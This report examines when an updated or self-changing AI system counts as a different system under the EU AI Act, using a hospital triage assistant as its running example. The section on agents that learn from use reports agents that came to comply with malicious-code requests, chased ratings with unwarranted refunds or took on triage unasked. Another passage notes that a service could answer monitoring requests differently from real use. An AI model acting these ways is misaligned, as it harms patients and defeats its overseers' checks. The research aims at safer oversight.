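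Such lists would help engineers decide quickly about an update, but the same change may belong on different lists for different products. Replacing a filter could be trivial in a tool that formats job adverts but dangerous in one that screens patients. CERRE allows for numerical thresholds where feasible. These would make the criteria more predictable, but someone would have to choose them for each kind of product.

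The word "significantly", which appears in neither Article 3(23) nor Recital 128, raises the threshold. Under the article it is enough that compliance "is affected", and under the recital that a change "may affect" it. There is a reasonable case for a higher threshold, since otherwise almost any update to a language model could need a new assessment. It would also suit companies that update their products often, probably including some of the CERRE members that supported the series. CERRE discussed the drafts with its corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups, but attributes the paper's views only to its author, Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg.

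### The six changes under the AI Act

These verdicts assume that the high-risk duties already apply and that the triage provider has completed an initial conformity assessment.

| Change | Likely verdict | Where lawyers could differ |
|---|---|---|
| A: monthly retraining | Not substantial if the provider planned the retraining and each released model passes the planned tests | Whether the provider must foresee the result or only the kind of change and its limits |
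| B: lower urgency cut-off | Not substantial within the range that the provider assessed | Whether using a built-in setting changes the system at all |
| C: supplier swaps the language model | Substantial if the provider had not planned the swap and it affects accuracy or bias | Whether an improvement affects compliance, and who made the change |
| D: six months of notes in memory | Not substantial if the provider assessed the memory and its limits beforehand | Whether storing notes counts as learning |
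| E: tool that books scans | Probably substantial, unless the provider planned and tested it | Whether booking scans falls within the original purpose |
| F: another firm recalibrates the risk score | Not substantial for the assistant | Whether the incoming score is part of the system |

In B, the provider can prevent much of the dispute by limiting the settings page to values it has tested. If it lets the hospital choose any cut-off, the hospital could argue that the provider foresaw every value. The provider could reply that its assessment covered only the values in the instructions for use. If the provider's argument succeeded, the hospital could become responsible for a new conformity assessment because a member of staff chose a cut-off outside those instructions.

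It is unclear who made the change in C. Under Article 25, any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make the model supplier the provider of a triage assistant it has never seen. The supplier would argue that it only changed its own model and the triage provider chose to keep using it. The supplier's reading seems better, because the triage provider knows the medical purpose and can test the new model against it, though this reading is less fair to the triage provider when the supplier gave no notice.

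For D, the provider could again argue that storing notes is normal use, not a change. If an authority disagreed, the provider could rely on the rule for systems that continue to learn. The weights stay the same, but Recital 128 defines learning by how the system carries out its functions, which stored notes can alter. The provider would then need to show that it had determined and assessed these changes in advance.

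In F, the triage provider still has to monitor the assistant after sale, and may find that its urgency scores have become unreliable since the recalibration. The obvious remedy is to adapt the assistant to the new risk scores. If the provider hadn't planned for that adaptation, it could be a substantial modification even though the recalibration was not.

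## Defining the system by its behaviour

A hospital can also define the system by what the assistant does, regardless of its files or the approved plan. Under this definition, the running system is the same as the baseline if its outputs on a stated set of inputs differ from the baseline's by no more than a stated tolerance.

"Behaves the same" has at least three meanings:

- **Same distribution:** for each input, both versions give every possible output with the same probability.
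- **No worse by a set margin:** the new version's accuracy is below the baseline's by less than an agreed amount.
- **Same decision:** the new version decides each individual case as the baseline did.

### Twenty patients the old version got right

Suppose the provider runs the old and new versions of the triage assistant on the same 1,000 patients. Each version sorts 950 of them correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
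|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 930 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 20 | 30 |

The old and new versions are both 95% accurate, so the new one counts as no worse under any margin. But it gets 20 patients wrong that the old version got right, and 20 right that the old version got wrong. If the first 20 have heart attacks with mild symptoms, and the other 20 have sprained ankles that the old version rated as too urgent, the update has made the emergency department more dangerous.

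Engineers call the 20 new errors negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem in image recognition, divides the number of flips by the total number of cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 2%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 20/950, or 2.1%. The figures are close here only because the old version was rarely wrong, so a contract that limits negative flips should specify the formula.

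Taken literally, the same-decision reading would also count the 20 corrected errors against the new version, which few people would want. A more sensible rule limits only the negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trains the new model under such a limit, keeping the rate of negative flips either at zero or below a chosen constant.

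An update can change the distribution of the assistant's outputs without changing any decision, for example by making it explain its scores at greater length while leaving every score the same. Decisions can also differ between runs when the distribution is unchanged, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the unmodified assistant scores a borderline patient as urgent on 60% of runs, two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. Before attributing flipped decisions to an update, the provider should run the old version twice on the same cases and count how often the decisions differ.

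### How often updates cause new errors

Flips are common even when the newer model is better overall. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query and compared the results with human grades. They changed only the model version. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1, but it wrongly graded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%, although the share of grades matching the human ones rose from 23% to 36% on one of the two sets of passages.

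Sheng and Lu found flips in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. One version of the Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. They also examined five updates within model families on a standard programming test. For each update, the old model had solved 43 to 125 of the problems analysed, and the new one failed 10 to 17 of those, at least 8% each time. These were fairly small models moving between public releases, so monthly retraining on similar data would probably cause fewer flips.

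If a provider could predict which patients an update will affect, a nurse could check only those. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities the model gives to its answers. None worked best for every task and update, and the old model's hardest cases accounted for only some of the flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) likewise notes that flips can affect images the old model classified with high confidence. Sheng and Lu also demonstrated a fallback that sends high-risk cases to the old model, but the provider would have to keep both versions running.

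### Testing whether two distributions are equal

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question of whether a hosted model matches a reference into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and collects several answers to each. For every pair of answers to one prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two contain the same token. It then calculates a distance:

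average matches within the reference + average matches within the hosted model − 2 × average matches between them

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, answers match across the two sets about as often as within each set, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose answers match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 between the sets. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance that large, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

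In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting models altered by rounding their weights to fewer digits or adding a hidden watermark to their text. It could also detect further training on 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

This sensitivity makes the equal-distribution reading very strict. Monthly retraining would almost always count as producing a different system, whether or not any patient's score changed. Gao and colleagues also found that their distance measure correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.392), so a large distance doesn't reliably indicate a large loss of quality.

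A pass can also mislead, because the test assumes the models are the same until the evidence shows otherwise. An auditor who collects too few answers will therefore usually find no difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models, warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because a pass covers only the samples the auditor evaluated.

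### Testing that the new version is no worse

In a non-inferiority test, like the one in the FDA's example of an intensive-care monitor, the provider has the burden of proof. It must show that the new version is not worse by the margin or more, so a provider that tests too few patients will usually fail.

Suppose both versions of the triage assistant are truly 95% accurate and the margin is 2 percentage points. The regulator accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, which corresponds to 1.96 in the formula. The provider wants a 90% chance of passing if the versions are equally good, which corresponds to 1.28. If each version is tested on different patients, the number needed per version is:

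(1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 2,500

The provider can do much better by running both versions on the same patients, because only those whom one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If that happens with 4% of patients, as in the example of the 20 patients, the number is:

(1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.04 / 0.02² ≈ 1,050

Pairing also saves doctors' time. When the only choice is between urgent and not urgent, two versions that agree are either both right or both wrong. A doctor therefore needs to decide the correct answer only for the 42 or so patients on whom the versions disagree.

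Halving the margin from 2 points to 1 quadruples the required sample, to about 10,000 patients per version or 4,200 pairs. A wider margin requires fewer patients but lets more harm through. In the example with 1,000 patients, the measured loss is zero and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √40 / 1,000, or about 1.2 points. This is well below the 2-point margin, so the update passes despite its 20 new errors.

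For rare but catastrophic errors, a regulator may want an absolute limit instead of a comparison. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the provider needs n cases without a single failure, where:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000

One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. Even with no failures, a provider that releases weekly and uses fresh cases each time would need 52 × 30,000 = 1.56 million cases a year. Agreement between versions no longer saves any work, because both could make the same fatal mistake. If a clinician spent two minutes on each case, the checking would take 52,000 hours a year, the work of about 30 full-time clinicians. Few providers could do this for every release, so most would have to rely partly on other evidence for rare failures, such as limits built into the software.

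### Unannounced changes in hosted models

The triage provider can run these tests on its own releases because it knows when they happen. It may not know when its supplier changes the language model, so it needs a cheap test that it can repeat constantly. Gao and colleagues applied their method to 31 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer hosted models, all serving versions of Meta's Llama. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of the published weights at both full and half precision. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

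Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) presented a far cheaper test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their program sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These vary slightly between requests, so the program compares averages. On 290 slightly altered copies of five models, the method scored 0.915 and Gao's test scored 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the prices they used, compared with $146 for Gao's test. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, provide the probabilities.

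A later method detects changes using only the model's replies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for inputs on which two candidates for the reply's first token are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. They found at least one such input for 78% of 131 endpoints.

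| Study | Endpoints | Observation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 | Compared with published weights, summer 2024 | 11 differed |
| Chauvin and colleagues, probabilities | 189 | Hourly for over four months | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints |
| Chauvin and colleagues, replies only | 53 | Daily for 23 days | 8 lasting changes |

Outsiders can rarely confirm these findings. In the study of probabilities, two providers didn't reply to questions about suspected changes and two others said they could not share details. One of the eight changes in the later study matches a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The rate of suspected changes varies widely between providers. The 37 suspected changes average 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

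*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service that sends a model 800 short requests at each check. Most of the service's developers work for the company that runs it. In trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and rounded weights at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in the randomness setting from 0.7 to 0.6. When it monitored one model at several hosts in November 2025, it flagged a change at nearly every check of one host and none at the model developer's own endpoint. Under a strict equal-distribution rule, a hospital using the unstable host would have had a new system several times a day.

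Other methods try to separate substitution from ordinary variation. *KBF* (2026) tests models at the limits of their factual knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged controls, though so small a number of controls is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also choose different settings and default instructions, so the method compares each service with a range of legitimate configurations instead of a single reference.

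For the triage provider, these monitors work best as alarms. In one case that Leshin and colleagues followed up, the host confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed, a kind of change that may not affect any patients. When an alarm goes off, the provider still has to run the paired test to find out whether the assistant has become worse.

### Update opacity

Even if the provider knows exactly what an update did, a nurse may see only that the assistant now gives a different score to a familiar kind of patient. Ferrario and Hatherley call this update opacity, meaning that experts can't explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. They say it can arise because the provider didn't keep the records needed to compare versions, because the records are in technical files that a clinician has no time to open during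 acute care, or because the clinician reads them but finds them too technical or abstract to use.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose using thresholds to notify users of a change only when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. If every change were announced, users would soon stop reading the notices, and a clinician gains little from learning that overnight retraining shifted the model's weights. A notice may be due even when the conformity assessment covered the change and Ferrario's trustworthiness level stayed the same. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to the parties, who must justify it for each system.

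In the example of the 20 patients, a threshold on negative flips within each group of patients could trigger a notice, while a threshold on overall accuracy would not, because accuracy didn't change. The notice could warn nurses that the assistant now misses more heart attacks with mild symptoms. Nurses who had learned to trust it on those patients would need that warning more than any accuracy figure.

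### What behavioural tests miss

The result can depend on which inputs are tested. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B passed Gao's test on Wikipedia passages and programming problems but failed on general instructions. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, agreement with the human grades on the same set of passages fell from 56% to 36% under one set of grading instructions and rose from 39% to 45% under another. A provider that picks its own test cases could therefore make many updates look harmless, deliberately or not. A regulator could reduce this risk by drawing fresh cases from hospital records and keeping them secret until the test.

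Testing usually misses rare failures. An error that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among 1,050 test cases. If 200 hospitals each use the assistant for 50,000 visits a year, the same error will affect about 1,000 patients a year.

A service can also respond differently to tests and to ordinary use. In their study of probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. A lone "x" would be easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed to avoid recognisable patterns, though it requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Differences can also arise by accident. According to the later study by Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected up to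 16% of requests to one of its models and went undetected for weeks. A few test requests could easily have missed them.

The triage provider can avoid much of this by testing on real arrivals. The old version scores each patient in the background while staff act only on the new version's scores, and the provider records where their scores differ. Because the patients are real, neither version can distinguish test cases from ordinary ones. This method works only if the old version can still run. If the supplier has withdrawn the model behind it, the provider has only the old version's stored answers and can't find out how it would have scored today's patients.

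The hardest objection is that matching behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee matching behaviour in conditions nobody has tested yet. Two versions can agree on every patient this winter and disagree about a new respiratory disease next winter, because they relied on different features of the notes to reach the same answers. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the related point that, for vehicles and robots, a model's strong benchmark results don't show that the whole system will behave correctly, or fail safely, when conditions change. Testing more cases of the same kind won't solve this. The provider can add unusual cases, but only ones it has thought of. A version list at least shows that a different model is running, which is a good reason for caution even when every behavioural test has passed.

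### The six changes under a behavioural definition

These verdicts assume that the provider tests the assistant on realistic cases.

| Change | Same distribution | No worse by a set margin | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monthly retraining | New almost every month | Same if the paired test passes | Same if negative flips stay below the limit |
| B: lower urgency cut-off | Same scores, new decisions | Depends on whether the test limits false alarms | New for patients between the two cut-offs |
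| C: supplier swaps the language model | New | Same if the paired test passes | Probably new, unless the limit on flips is generous |
| D: six months of notes in memory | New if the notes affect any output | Same if the test passes with the notes loaded | Depends on how many patients the notes affect |
| E: tool that books scans | New | Same for urgency scores; bookings have no baseline | Same for urgency scores, if the tool's description doesn't alter them |
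| F: another firm recalibrates the risk score | Depends on where the test starts | Depends on where the test starts | Depends on where the test starts |

For A and C, the non-inferiority test is the most useful, preferably combined with a limit on negative flips in each important patient group. It lets the hospital keep a model that has changed internally but works as well as before, and it doesn't depend on the supplier being honest about the swap.

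In B, a test without a limit on false alarms would approve any lower cut-off.

For D, even a test with the hospital's own notes may be out of date within days. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. A behavioural test can detect this drift, but the provider would still need records of the notes to find out why it happened.

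E shows a gap in the definition itself. The old assistant never booked scans, so there is nothing to compare the new assistant's bookings with. The provider could report that every urgency score is unchanged even while the assistant orders unnecessary scans. A behavioural definition therefore needs a further rule: a system that gains a new kind of action counts as a different system until someone has assessed it.

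Behavioural testing is also the first approach that can reliably detect F, provided the test starts from patients' original data. Last year's records contain last year's risk scores, so if the provider replays them, the assistant responds exactly as it did before. If the other firm's system calculates new risk scores from the original data, the changed urgency scores appear at once. For this, the provider needs that firm's permission to run its system in the test, or has to wait for enough real patients to arrive.

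## Systems that change themselves through use

An agent that writes its own memory, edits its own instructions or adds tools while it runs can change before the results of a behavioural test arrive. All three definitions have trouble with such a system. A version list that includes memory goes out of date whenever the agent writes a note. An envelope needs a list of permitted changes, and the agent may build a tool that nobody thought to list. Under the behavioural definition, the test cases themselves can leave notes in the memory, so the tester has to work on a copy while the original keeps changing in the hospital.

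### How identical copies diverge

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a self-changing agent by four components: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the steps it follows on a task. If θᵢ is the state of all four before task i, the next state is:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the record of what the agent did on the task, rᵢ is the feedback it received, and f is the rule it uses to update itself.

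Two hospitals that install the triage assistant on the same Monday start with the same θ and the same f. They see different patients, so by Tuesday their copies differ. Even the same patients in a different order could produce different copies, because notes about the first patient can affect how the assistant handles the second. Feedback can widen the difference if nurses at one hospital rate the assistant highly when the queue moves fast and nurses at the other do so when it flags every doubtful case. The same rule then moves one copy toward speed and the other toward caution.

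A regulator that approves such an agent approves both its starting state and the way it changes, and can't judge every copy by inspecting one. Suppose 200 hospitals use the assistant and 10 of the copies have learned a dangerous behavior. An inspector who examines 10 hospitals at random has a 59% chance of missing all 10 of those copies. The provider could keep the copies alike by pooling what they learn, but then a dangerous behavior learned by one copy could spread to all 200 hospitals.

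### Who made the change

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. This rule works when a company decides to modify a system. When the assistant stores a note on its own, nobody has made that decision, and the obvious candidates for the party that modified it are the provider that designed the memory and the hospital whose use filled it.

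The Act's definition of an AI system suggests that the provider is responsible for changes that come from use. It covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues read as including accumulated memory and adjustment to feedback. On that reading, the notes are part of the product the provider put on the market, and a hospital that only uses the assistant hasn't modified it.

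That seems right for notes the assistant writes under its default settings, but wrong if a consultant tells it to remember to always downgrade chest pain in patients under 30. In that case the hospital has given an instruction, and the software has only stored it. Tools are harder because the provider may have built the ability to install them, the hospital may have switched it on, and a third party may have written the code. A workable rule would assign each change to the party that granted the permission that allowed it, so the provider's logs would have to record who granted each permission.

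An agent can also take on a new purpose. CERRE considers a general-purpose agent that is connected to an organisation's systems and contributes to a high-risk purpose, although no operator deployed it for one. For example, a hospital might ask an office agent to shorten waiting times, and the agent might begin to reorder the intake list by its own estimate of urgency. It would then be performing triage, which the hospital did not deploy it to do. CERRE finds Article 25's rule on changed purposes ill-suited to such cases and wants guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the operator.

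### Experiments on agents that learned from use

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean changes a system makes to itself that lead to undesirable or harmful results, and they measured how far safety fell in several agents. One of these, a programming agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and summarized its experience as written strategies. The researchers then asked it for malicious code, with and without those strategies in the prompt.

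In another experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the workflow of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers kept the arrangement that scored best on programming problems and gave the agent the same malicious requests before and after the change.

| Agent and measure | Before | After | After an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
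| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The weights stayed the same in both experiments, so comparing them would have shown no change. A test of programming skill would probably have shown the new workflow as an improvement, since the researchers selected it for that skill. Nothing in the workflow looked dangerous either. The agent made three independent attempts at each task and then chose one, tending to pick the most detailed. For a malicious request, the most detailed answer could be working attack code instead of a harmless simulation.

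The added instructions simply told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the final step of the workflow to pay attention to safety. Neither instruction restored the original level of safety.

The memory result needs some caution. The agent's prompt contained no strategies before the change and a set of programming advice afterwards, so the added length alone might have lowered refusals. Testing the agent with a neutral text of the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of the advice.

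A second set of memory tests is closer to hospital work. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply. Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With it, the average unsafe rate was 71.8%, and the instruction to treat memories as references lowered this only to 51.4%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate. Because the researchers wrote the records, these figures measure how easily a misleading record can sway a model, not how often ordinary use produces one.

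Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build up memory over 100 simulated rounds and asked it ten test questions every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Models that trained themselves by setting and solving their own programming tasks instead became less safe gradually over 200 steps, even though their training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. One of them gave safe answers 59.5% of the time after self-training, and further safety training raised this only to 62.75%, still below its original level.

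Monthly tests would suit the gradual decline but not the sudden one. A triage assistant could pass on the first of the month and pick up a bad rule on the third. The provider could instead treat each new note as a small release, holding it back until the assistant has passed a short test with the note loaded. This would slow learning, and notes that are harmless separately might still do harm together.

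Agents also acted unsafely with tools, in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. Each model received 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could build a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second, where there was a security risk. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, so scanning each new tool for flaws would not have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, made these assessments.

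Public code was even riskier. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects. When asked to turn the samples into tools, the best model refused only 7.3% of them. An explicit instruction to check the project's safety beforehand raised the refusal rate to 69%. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing permissions outside the generative model, so that a triage assistant that misjudged a tool would still be unable to install it.

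All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Requests for malicious code are also very different from emergency triage. But the provider of an assistant that learns through use should still test more than the skill it is learning, because the agents refused fewer malicious-code requests as they practised something else.

### Small losses that add up

Ordinary updates can gradually make a system less accurate, even if the system never changes itself. Suppose the triage provider's plan allows each monthly version to be up to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the one before. After a year, twelve permitted updates could have lowered the assistant's accuracy from 95% to 89%. At a hospital with 50,000 visits a year, that would mean 3,000 more patients sorted wrongly each year.

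Comparing every version with the original baseline stops this. If the total allowance is 1 point, no version may fall below 94% on the original test, however many updates the provider makes. But the baseline itself can become outdated, as in this example:

| | Patients from the year of approval | Patients two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 95% | 90% |
| Current version | 93% | 94% |

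The current version scores 2 points worse than the approved one on the earlier patients, and fails. But it scores 4 points better on today's patients, so going back to the approved version would harm them.

Testing only on today's patients avoids that mistake but can let accuracy fall below the level the regulator originally accepted. A version that scores 89.5% on them passes because it is within a point of the approved version's 90%, even though the regulator originally accepted the assistant at 95%. The regulator could add an absolute floor, such as 93% on current patients. But if an outbreak made patients so hard to sort that no version could reach 93%, the hospital would have to stop using the best tool it had, or the regulator would have to lower the floor.

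The regulator could also reset the baseline once a year. With an allowance of 1 point against each new baseline, the assistant could lose at most 1 point a year instead of 6. It could still decline over a decade, so the regulator should compare each new baseline with the first one and justify the difference.

CERRE proposes a similar safeguard for the AI Act, with periodic reassessments of whether a series of updates, each too small to be a substantial modification, together amount to one. It adds that the EU's AI Office should weigh these reassessments against the extra compliance burden.

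That burden depends on what a reassessment involves. One paired comparison a year between the current and approved versions would add little to the tests the triage provider already runs on twelve releases. A full conformity assessment every year would cost far more and could lead a small provider to update less often. CERRE's wording suggests the lighter option, since the reassessment is meant to determine whether the updates crossed the threshold, and a new conformity assessment would follow only if they had.

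A fixed date is a poor trigger for reassessing an agent with memory. If the assistant picks up a bad rule at a random point in the year, an annual check will find it six months later on average. The provider could instead reassess after a set number of new notes, or whenever the assistant gains a new kind of tool.

### Where the system ends

Changes can accumulate across systems as well as over time. In CERRE's surgical pathway, recalibrating the risk system can make the ward alarm less reliable. A bed-management system uses the alarm's output to help allocate intensive-care beds and decide on discharges, and an anaesthesia advice system suggests more caution for patients with a high risk rating. The risk system's vendor had already declared the recalibration in a change plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification, and nobody modified the other three systems. Each vendor may have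 followed the rules even though the pathway as a whole became more dangerous.

Suppose the hospital performs 5,000 operations a year and the recalibration moves 6% of patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk class. The alarm then applies looser thresholds to 300 more patients a year. Many of them may be at low risk, but the alarm's makers chose those thresholds for the old low-risk group. That group may have included fewer elderly patients, whose decline can look different. If the alarm misses a patient who is getting worse, the bed system may also recommend moving that patient out of intensive care.

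One response is to treat the linked systems as one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do this when deciding whether a system is high-risk. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, several systems count as one if they form part of a more complex system whose combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a triage product into one module that summarises notes and another that sorts the summaries.

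The draft extends this to agents that coordinate linked actions, provided the actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose", as the software vendor Enzai quotes it. The word "intended" could exclude the office agent that began reordering the intake list by itself.

The draft also doesn't specify when a combined system has changed. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that it covers only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow. All four surgical systems are already high-risk, so classifying them together would add little. If the Commission applied the same approach to modifications, the recalibration would be a change to one four-part system. But nobody has assessed the four parts together, so there would be no baseline or list of planned changes to compare the recalibration with. Because the hospital connected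 the systems, it might also become the provider of the combination and have to assess products from four vendors, which few hospitals could do.

It may be more practical to keep the four systems separate and write down what each one assumes about its inputs. Zheng and colleagues recommend such specifications for vehicles and robots with AI components. A specification states the conditions under which a component should work and the properties its outputs should have, and the component reports when those conditions no longer hold.

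The specification for the ward alarm could record the share of patients in each risk class when the makers validated it. If the high-risk share fell from 20% to 14%, the software would alert the hospital, which could ask the vendor for a new test. The triage assistant could detect a recalibrated risk score (change F) in the same way. This check would miss a recalibration that moved equal numbers of patients into and out of each class, unless the vendor also updated the version label. It also doesn't settle who pays for the repair.

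### Permission that lasts only while the evidence does

A regulator could also grant permission that expires unless recent evidence supports it, instead of deciding whether the changed system is still the approved one.

For robots, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, set out a scheme in which each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. A copy that has behaved well in one care home therefore earns nothing for a copy in another. The way a robot learns limits how independently it may work:

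| How the robot's behaviour changes | Highest autonomy allowed |
|---|---|
| It stays frozen | Limited high autonomy |
| Only through tested, versioned releases | Limited high autonomy |
| Through learning on site | Conditional autonomy, one level lower |
| Through learning shared across a fleet | Supervised work, two levels lower, unless each site controls the updates |

In their example, a robot delivers meals in a care home under supervision. To get permission to work more independently, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved injury or near miss. If its figures later worsen, the scheme suspends the permission and lowers the robot's autonomy by one level, without waiting for a human decision. A minor injury or near miss also suspends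 the permission, and any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it.

These thresholds are weaker than they look. The permitted rate allows one intervention in 400 hours, and a robot that needs help twice as often would still pass about 41% of the time. A longer trial would help if the robot did not change. But at four hours of meal rounds a day, 400 hours take more than three months, and a robot that learns on site may behave differently by the end. The operating record would also show a sudden change like the customer-service agent's only after it had affected residents. The site operator has a reason to record fewer interventions, because it depends on the robot and helps decide on the permission.

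Separate permission for each site also takes a lot of staff time. If a regulator applied the 400-hour rule to a triage assistant in 200 hospitals, staff would have to supervise it for a total of 80,000 hours.

The scheme has not been put into practice. Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which drafted the scheme's certification and permission rules. They call it a proposal for testing and comment, describe the care-home case as illustrative, and acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds empirically. One condition is that before a robot starts even provisional work, its model should break safety constraints in fewer than 15% of relevant test scenarios. This may be unattainable, since they report that no major model, including GPT-5, got below 30% on an earlier version of the benchmark.

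Permission could also be a certificate that other software can read. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes scoring each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. By default, a high-risk deployment must reach the threshold on all five. The authority then issues a digitally signed certificate with a scope, conditions and an expiry date. Hospitals and insurers can check it automatically, and the authority can revoke it after a serious incident or a change beyond the approved scope. The hospital using the triage assistant would learn of a revocation at once instead of at the next audit.

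A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the evidence since the assessment, but the evidence may no longer describe the assistant. Eide and Holt concede that their plan to anchor records on a blockchain has the same limitation. Somebody still has to repeat the tests, and if the assistant has memory, they have to test a current copy from each hospital.

The scoring rule also needs work. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet approves a system only if its lowest score is high enough. Unless lower scores mean greater risk, a more dangerous system would qualify more easily. The paper outlines a rollout starting with insurers and critical infrastructure in 2026–2027, but reports no trial.

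A continuous assurance case would allow finer distinctions. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step, and a continuous one is updated as new evidence arrives. Suppose one step in the triage assistant's case is that it identifies at least 90% of urgent patients over 80, based on a test result that expires after 30 days. If the provider misses the next test, that step lapses, but the evidence that nurses understand the screen remains valid. The hospital could then sort patients over 80 by hand and keep using the assistant for everyone else.

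Zheng and colleagues want the specifications behind such arguments to change along with the model, its training data and the evidence from use. They present this as a research agenda and list certification over a system's whole life among the open challenges. They also include Simplex, an older control design in which monitoring software switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one when something goes wrong. A hospital would need a similar fallback under any of these schemes. If the assistant's permission lapses at night with a full waiting room, the nurses must have a manual procedure ready and enough recent practice to use it.

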